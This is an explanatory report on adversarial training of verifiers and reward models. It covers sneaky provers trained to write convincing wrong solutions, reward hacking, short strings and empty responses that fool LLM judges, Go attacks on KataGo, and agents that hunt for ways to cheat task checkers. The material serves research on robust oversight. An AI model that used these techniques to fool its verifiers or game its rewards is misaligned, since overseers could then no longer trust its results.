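A verifier can appear to improve by learning which role the prover was playing. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly correct, and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong. If the two roles also differ in writing style, the verifier can predict the label from style without checking the mathematics. Including equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions does not prevent this, because most of the correct ones still come from the helpful prover and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky prover.

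Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by training a very small model to tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. With the signed reward, the small model's AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but in the last round it stayed near 0.5, no better than guessing. By then the sneaky prover had learned to write much like the helpful one, so the verifier could no longer gain much by judging surface style.

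With the gated reward, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. The number of steps needed for a successful attack fell between the second and fourth rounds and started to rise only from the sixth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that these two facts are connected. The gated reward lets the sneaky prover produce many wrong answers before it learns to make them convincing, so it may develop a distinctive style from which the verifier learns little about correctness. They did not test this by removing the difference in style while keeping the reward the same, and they say that the gated reward might have worked better with other settings.

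The same problem could affect other forms of adversarial training. If every attack in a training set comes from one model and most correct solutions come from another, the verifier may learn to detect the attacking model. It could then do very well on new attacks from that model while accepting the same mathematical error in a solution from another source. Training a small classifier to identify the source of each solution would check for this and take little compute.

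### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The relative size of the verifier strongly affected the results.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and the provers became weak |
| 1/1,000 | Attacks took longer over the rounds but could still succeed |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust |

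With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to write long passages of repetitive filler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts", switched from years to dollars, and answered 385 instead of 45. A verifier this weak may be unable to check a solution even when the prover makes every step clear, in which case more examples of its mistakes would help little.

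The failure of the largest verifier is more surprising, since larger verifiers had otherwise been harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. If so, developers should be cautious about using copies of one model as both generator and verifier, as many systems do. But the team did not tune the training settings separately for each size, and they say poor settings might explain both failures.

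### Rounds of training on the score alone

Developers can also run the rounds without a sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover to maximise the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct, until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. They then collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from different points in the prover's training, added them to the verifier's data and started again. They call this iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

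Unlike in on-policy refresh, the prover keeps training past the point where it is useful, so that its reward hacking exposes the verifier's errors. Labelling the solutions still requires known answers, but the prover's reward does not depend on them.

The prover generally took longer to reach the 20% threshold in later rounds, although one verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute got somewhat worse during retraining. Verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's compute improved the most. The retrained verifiers were also better at choosing among balanced sets of correct and incorrect solutions.

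But the verifiers did not always become more resistant to sneaky provers trained with the signed or gated reward. A prover rewarded only for a high score can earn it with correct solutions, whereas a sneaky prover has to look from the start for errors the verifier will accept. Training against provers rewarded only for their score may therefore teach a verifier to resist the exploits that ordinary optimisation finds first, but leave it vulnerable to an attacker that searches for others.

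### Reproducing the game with smaller models

All the results from 2024 come from one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. Each problem has a known final answer, which the game needs to reward the sneaky prover and label its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a verifier trained on such problems might also work where answers are unknown, but they did not test this.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated the experiment on similar problems with openly available models. They used copies of Llama-2-7b-chat as provers and copies of Qwen2-1.5B as verifiers. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it would not have to find the right solution before writing an incorrect one. They also changed the reinforcement-learning method and the scaling of the rewards, partly because training was otherwise too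 slow.

In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data, so Kim and Lee stopped. This failure agrees with the earlier finding that the verifier becomes harder to fool. The attacker could also have been weak, because they trained only a small number of additional weights in the prover instead of the whole model.

Kim and Lee's main concern was that the game lowered the prover's accuracy. In the 2024 experiment, the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to get the right answer. They therefore divided the work between two models. A solver learns to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator also has a sneaky version, which writes convincing solutions with wrong answers.

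| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator preserved the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so it lost almost no accuracy. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee note that the original game may have done badly in their reproduction partly because the prover had no space to reason before writing its final solution.

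They also changed the weighting of the training data, giving each round twice the weight of the one before. After round 8, about half of the verifier's data would come from the latest translators and only about 0.2% from the starting ones. This focuses training on the newest attacks, but errors that appeared only at the beginning become rare in the data, and the verifier may lose the ability to catch them.

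One of their examples shows the limits of labelling by final answer. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. By round 8, the sneaky translator correctly calculated 126 books for the second day and gave that as the answer. The faithful translator also calculated 126, then gave the correct total of 168. Neither solution shows the addition of 42 and 126, so the verifier can't tell which is correct by checking the written steps and must do the addition itself. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

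### Beyond school mathematics

Hammond and Adam-Day applied the idea to computer programs. They took correct solutions to programming problems and used GPT-4o-mini to insert subtle bugs, keeping only versions that failed at least one test. A verifier based on GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program was correct, with help or interference from provers based on GPT-4o. Over eight rounds, they retrained the models from the original weights each time, as Kirchner and colleagues had, using successful conversations from all the rounds so far.

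Every version of the game produced a more accurate verifier than training the verifier alone did. The best versions let the verifier question one or two provers over several messages and improved accuracy by about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most versions reduced this number, which suggests they removed some consistent errors as well as random ones.

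Part of the gain in accuracy may come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone initially rejected too many programs. Because the researchers kept only its correct verdicts for retraining, the retraining data contained few examples of acceptance, and the verifier went on to accept even fewer programs. When they replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its average accuracy rose considerably. The same change had little effect on the average accuracy of the verifiers trained in the game, but it reduced the number of cases they always got wrong.

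More recent models have played a similar game without any training for it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to judge them in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 conversations (6.1%). When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

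These rates apply only to a prover following one of two prompts. Unlike the OpenAI team's sneaky provers, which trained against a verifier for thousands of steps, this prover could not learn from its failures across conversations. The paper therefore does not treat 9.1% as an upper limit on how often a prover that adapts to the verifier could succeed.

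## What adversarial retraining gains over other training data, and which attacks still succeed

Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became harder to fool over the training rounds, but finding attacks takes much more computation than sampling ordinary solutions. The extra computation is worthwhile only if attacks improve a verifier more than the same number of ordinary solutions would. A direct test would retrain two copies of one verifier on the same number of labelled solutions, one copy on the current generator's ordinary solutions and the other on an attacker's solutions. The closest experiments compare other pairs of data sources or change something else at the same time.

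### Old solutions against fresh ones

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single language model both to write programs and to judge them. When judging, the model compares two programs for the same task and scores each from 1 to 10. Automated tests determine which programs are correct, and the model earns a reward when its scores match the test results. In the main version, the model judges programs it wrote in the same training step. In the alternative, it judges eight programs per task that it wrote before this training began.

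Each trained model then wrote several programs per task and chose one by comparing them in pairs. The model that had judged its own current programs did better on every programming benchmark. This favours fresh data, but it doesn't show how much the judging improved, because the same network writes and judges the programs. Singh and colleagues found that learning to judge also made it better at writing, so a higher final score could come from better programs or from better choices among them.

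Using one network to both write and judge programs also creates an incentive to write empty ones, because they are the easiest to judge and the model earns rewards for correct verdicts. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues train the model to judge only pairs that include at least one correct program. Without such a rule, the errors in the fresh data could become easier to catch as training goes on, whereas an attacker makes them harder to catch.

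In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied training without known answers. Their model answers each question 64 times. If at least 60% of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the label for training both the generator and the verifier. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks the leading candidates and helps choose the label. When the researchers stopped updating the verifier, its error rate rose above 35%, and the generator's accuracy on AIME 2025 ended at 9.8% instead of 18.2%.

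The verifier in that comparison stayed at the level of the starting model and was not trained on a fixed set of solutions, so the experiment compares training a verifier with not training it. Neither this study nor *V1* has an attacker, and the generator made all the errors in their data while trying to be right. Both studies give some reason to keep a verifier up to date, but neither measures the effect of adversarial search.

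### Adding a thousand attacks per round

Bukharin and colleagues compared the attacks that Adv-RM finds with another kind of extra training data. They paired each attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt, one that the reward model had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary response as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process once.

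Bukharin and colleagues tested the result by using their reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps with the adversarially trained reward model as with an ordinary one. Training with the adversarially trained model was also more stable than training with an average of several reward models.

The most informative baseline was RRM, which adds comparisons between responses to a prompt and random responses to other prompts, so it needs no search. The researchers tried adding two, three and five times as many examples as the original data contained. RRM worked well, but training with Adv-RM was much more stable, even though Adv-RM added only a small number of attacks.

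However, a response to the wrong prompt is usually a crude error. The study did not test a harder baseline, which would have been poor responses from the current generator. It therefore shows that adversarial retraining has an advantage over random data, but not over on-policy refresh.

Adv-RM mainly delayed reward hacking. In an experiment that used a large reward model in place of human judgment, it only slightly raised the best quality the generator reached. The overall score on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who looked only at that score would see little benefit from the attacks. The score rose from 61.2 to 64.0 on the benchmark's harder chat questions and fell from 97.2 to 96.1 on ordinary chat.

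The method took three times as much computation as ordinary training. An ordinary run took 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the generator. Each round of attacks adds 192 hours to train the attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. At 1,000 pairs per round, the added time is about 13 minutes per pair.

### Training against one attack and testing with another

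An attacker finds only some of a verifier's weaknesses, so robustness to its attacks may not extend to other attacks. Tamber and colleagues tested this with reward models and models that rank search results. They altered responses during training and added a penalty whenever the altered version scored higher than the original. The penalty requires no separate labeller, because adding typos or irrelevant text should never raise a score.

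They trained reward models against several kinds of alteration and then attacked each model in four ways. Three attacks edit a bad response until it outscores a good one. The first uses typos and word swaps, the second uses token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients, and the third uses plausible replacements suggested by another language model. The fourth attack inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises. The figures are success rates.

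| Training against | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Typos and word swaps | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Small shifts in the model's internal representation of words | 89% | 93% | 98% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
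| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.2% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Training against typos also helped against gradient-guided swaps, and vice versa, but none of the training did much to stop plausible replacements. The combined training raised the average number of search steps for that attack from 49 to 83, which slowed the attack but didn't prevent it. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method gave perfect robustness to any attack.

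Training against one attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another. In models that rerank search results, training against inserted text raised the success rate of typo attacks from 94% to 96%.

The combined training hardly changed ordinary performance, with average accuracy on two preference tests falling from 63.3% to 62.9%. When the reward models were used to train generators under the stronger of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred the generator trained with the adversarially trained reward model in 46% of comparisons and the other generator in 40%. The preferred generator had also moved less from its starting point.

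These attacks show that robustness to one kind of edit may not extend to another. Because they change wording rather than reasoning, they provide little evidence about whether a verifier that learns to catch misused theorems would also catch ignored conditions.

### A new search against hardened judges

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested judges that compare a response with a reference answer and reply yes or no. Their attack looks for short strings that language models are likely to produce and that a judge accepts as a complete answer. To make a judge more resistant to the attack, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half included the strings alone, realistic wrong answers, and solutions containing the strings.

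They then used one judge, Qwen3-30B, to provide the reward for training a small generator. They ran the training ten times with the original judge and ten times with the hardened version on each of two sets of problems. Each run produced 8,000 responses.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
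| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Responses with the right answer | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The medians are a better guide to a typical run, because a few runs with the original judge went very badly. One of the GSM8K runs had 5,629 false positives.

Hardening also closed a loophole that arose in the generator's own responses. Most of the original judge's false positives were empty responses, and their number across all the runs fell from 11,594 to 74. Li, Wu and Liu consider this generalisation beyond the strings their search had found.

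New strings could still fool the hardened judges. The researchers repeated the search on two other language models with a different random seed, collected 3,954 strings, and tested them on four hardened versions of three judges. On average, at least one string fooled the judge on 8.75% to 31% of problems, depending on the version. For the hardened Qwen3-30B, the rate was 10.25%, compared with 0.42% on an earlier test with strings it had not trained on.

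These rates are high partly because a single success among thousands of strings counts against the judge, and they don't measure how often a generator would find such a string. But they show the danger of relying on a single attacker. When Li, Wu and Liu searched for strings that would fool the hardened Qwen3-30B itself, none of the 807 candidates worked. Bukharin and colleagues stopped retraining when their attacker no longer succeeded, and under that rule this judge would have received no further retraining.

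A judge that resists known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. Zhao and colleagues made a judge more robust by training it on truncated responses labelled incorrect, without searching for attacks. When Li, Wu and Liu tested that judge, the ten stock responses that Zhao and colleagues had picked by hand fooled it on at most 0.02% of problems, but newly discovered strings fooled it on 2% to 10%.

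A verifier that resists the new strings may still be unsafe as a source of reward. One specialised verifier accepted them on less than 4% of problems in every test set, but all five training runs that used it collapsed. When a response broke off before giving an answer, the verifier generated an answer of its own while reasoning and approved the response. The search for short strings had not tested for this error.

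### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The longest contest between attacker and defender among these studies is in the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, though the same attacker lost to amateurs.

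Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the updated KataGo. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. By the end, KataGo could usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds.

They then trained a new attacker that had played no part in these rounds, using less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 81% of its games against the final KataGo. The attacker still used a ring, but with a different shape and different stones around it. People handle such variations easily, but KataGo had not learned what they have in common.

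The training made attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions before each move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions.

Go programs choose moves rather than judge solutions, so the comparison with verifiers is only an analogy. In some ways, though, a Go program should be easier to defend. The rules limit what an attacker can do on each turn and always determine who won, so mislabelled examples cannot explain KataGo's failure. A verifier for written mathematics faces many more possible attacks and often has less reliable labels.

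The computation needed to find attacks limits how much of this variety training can cover. In the Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make KataGo fully robust. They suggest developing ways to find attacks with less computation.

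### Attackers that repeat one trick

Reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker repeat whatever worked first. A thousand of its solutions may then contain variants of the same error, so the verifier learns nothing new from most of them. Bukharin and colleagues found that about 1,000 attacks gave the best results and that adding more made the final generator worse. They suspect that the attacks were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them.

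Li, Wu and Liu tested the effect of variety more directly. They sorted 265 strings into nine kinds by form. Two kinds accounted for 230, while five others had at most two strings each. The researchers then hardened Omni-Judge, a judge for mathematical answers, with different selections of these strings and attacked it with strings found on other model families.

| Strings used for hardening | Problems on which a new string succeeded | Correct answers accepted |
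|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Five, each of a different kind | 1% | 83.5% |
| Ten, covering all nine kinds | 4% | 100% |
| Ten that had fooled models on the most problems | 98% | 100% |
| Ten that Zhao and colleagues picked by hand | 15% | 100% |
| Fifty, 41 of them of two kinds | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each kind | 10% | 100% |

Hardening the judge with the ten most effective strings left it far more vulnerable than no hardening at all, while using ten varied strings nearly solved the problem. The varied strings also did better than the hand-picked ones, which suggests that a search can help if developers choose varied results from it. When all 265 strings were used without equal weights, attacks succeeded 32% of the time, no better than with the original judge.

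Each row comes from a single training run, and the pattern did not appear in every judge. Another judge, based on a Qwen model, accepted at most 1% of new attacks whether the researchers used five, ten, twenty or fifty strings. Its strings were more evenly mixed across kinds.

Equal weights help only with kinds of attack that someone has found and can tell apart. Short strings are easy to sort by form, but mathematical mistakes are much harder to sort by the misunderstanding behind them. Two automatic grouping methods failed even for the strings, with new attacks succeeding on at least 96% of problems.

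Training several different attackers can also add variety. Tamber and colleagues' combined training, which used several kinds of alteration, was generally the most robust of their methods. But it failed against plausible replacements, which were absent from its training examples. Attackers that all start from the same model or search in the same way may leave similar gaps.

### Forgetting and cycling

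A verifier retrained only on the latest attacks may lose the ability to catch earlier ones. If the attacker then returns to an old error, the two can cycle through the same errors and corrections without the verifier improving overall.

For example, suppose the correct solutions to a set of problems have between 5 and 15 lines, and a verifier checks only length.

1. The attacker writes wrong solutions of two lines. The verifier learns to accept anything longer than four lines.
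2. The attacker switches to wrong solutions of 40 lines. The verifier trains on these alone and learns to accept anything shorter than 20 lines.
3. The attacker goes back to two lines, which the verifier now accepts again.

The verifier learns to reject the latest attack in every round, but after the third round it is back to where it was after the first. Keeping the two-line solutions in the training data would break the cycle if the verifier can learn both a lower and an upper limit on length. If it can learn only one limit, no amount of old data will help, because it must either accept one kind of wrong solution or reject correct solutions too.

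The Go experiment supports keeping old attacks in the training data. KataGo's data still included games from every earlier round, which Tseng and colleagues give as the reason it could still beat the old attackers. The attackers' own training data did not go back as far, but they usually beat earlier versions of KataGo anyway. The two sides were therefore not repeating the same strategies, and KataGo lost to new versions of the ring rather than to attacks it had forgotten.

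The training data also needs to keep including ordinary errors, because an attacker has no reason to write errors that the verifier already rejects, and without them the verifier may forget how to reject them. Adding old outputs to the training data prevented this kind of forgetting in Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments.

### Ordinary data and the rejection of correct work

Training on attacks can also make a model worse at its ordinary task. This happened in question answering before language models were commonly used as verifiers. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either normally or to make a model answer wrongly. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources.

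The strength of the model that people have to fool also matters. For *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote questions about short texts, and each question had to fool one of three models. The researchers trained models on these questions and tested them on SQuAD, a standard set of ordinary questions, scoring how well the words in each answer matched the correct ones from 0 to 100. Two stronger models trained on questions that fooled BiDAF, the weakest of the three, scored only 2.1 and 2.8 points lower than when trained on SQuAD itself. Scores fell gradually as the model that people had to fool became stronger. BiDAF scored more than 30 points lower when trained on any of the adversarial sets than when trained on SQuAD.

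These experiments replaced ordinary questions with adversarial ones. More recent methods add attacks to ordinary data, which may explain why they do less damage. Bukharin and colleagues kept all the original preferences, and KataGo played most of its games against itself. Still, the question-answering results show that success on adversarial tests does not guarantee success elsewhere.

For a verifier, the damage can be that it rejects correct solutions, and one cause is an unbalanced training set. Suppose a verifier was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and its scores are accurate probabilities. A solution that scores 0.6 has odds of 3 to 2 in favour of being correct. If developers double the number of incorrect solutions and the new ones resemble the old, retraining halves the odds to 3 to 4. The score falls to 0.43, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 now rejects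 the solution.

Adding equally many correct solutions prevents this shift, but balance alone doesn't ensure that a judge accepts correct answers. Li, Wu and Liu used equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples every time, yet the judge they hardened with only five strings rejected 16.5% of correct answers. It also had the lowest false-positive rate of all the versions they tried, so a developer who measured only successful attacks would have chosen it.

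Tests that compare pairs of responses can miss this problem. RewardBench and the preference tests that Tamber and colleagues used check whether the better response scores higher. If retraining lowered every score by the same amount, these test results would not change, but a verifier with a fixed threshold would reject more correct solutions. Developers therefore need to measure the false-negative rate separately, on correct solutions from ordinary generators as well as from the attacker's starting model.

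### Attackers that took no part in the training

A fair test of robustness needs new attackers, but few studies of verifiers in reinforcement learning use them. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Almost all the remedies in the survey had been tested against only one kind of verifier error.

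Recent work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, tests verifiers more strictly. These verifiers are mostly programs that check whether an agent completed its task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one copy of Gemini 3 Flash looks for ways to cheat the verifier and another repairs it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacks the repaired verifier, once without help and once with descriptions of exploits that people and other companies' models had found. The researchers also measure how many attempts at a valid solution the repaired verifier accepts.

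*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests attackers from three companies under three conditions. None of the attackers have seen the earlier attacks or repairs. In the first condition, they are given only the task and the goal of cheating. In the second, they also get descriptions of common exploits, and in the third, they get the checker's source code instead of those descriptions. An attack counts only if it earns the reward and another language model confirms that it was a cheat.
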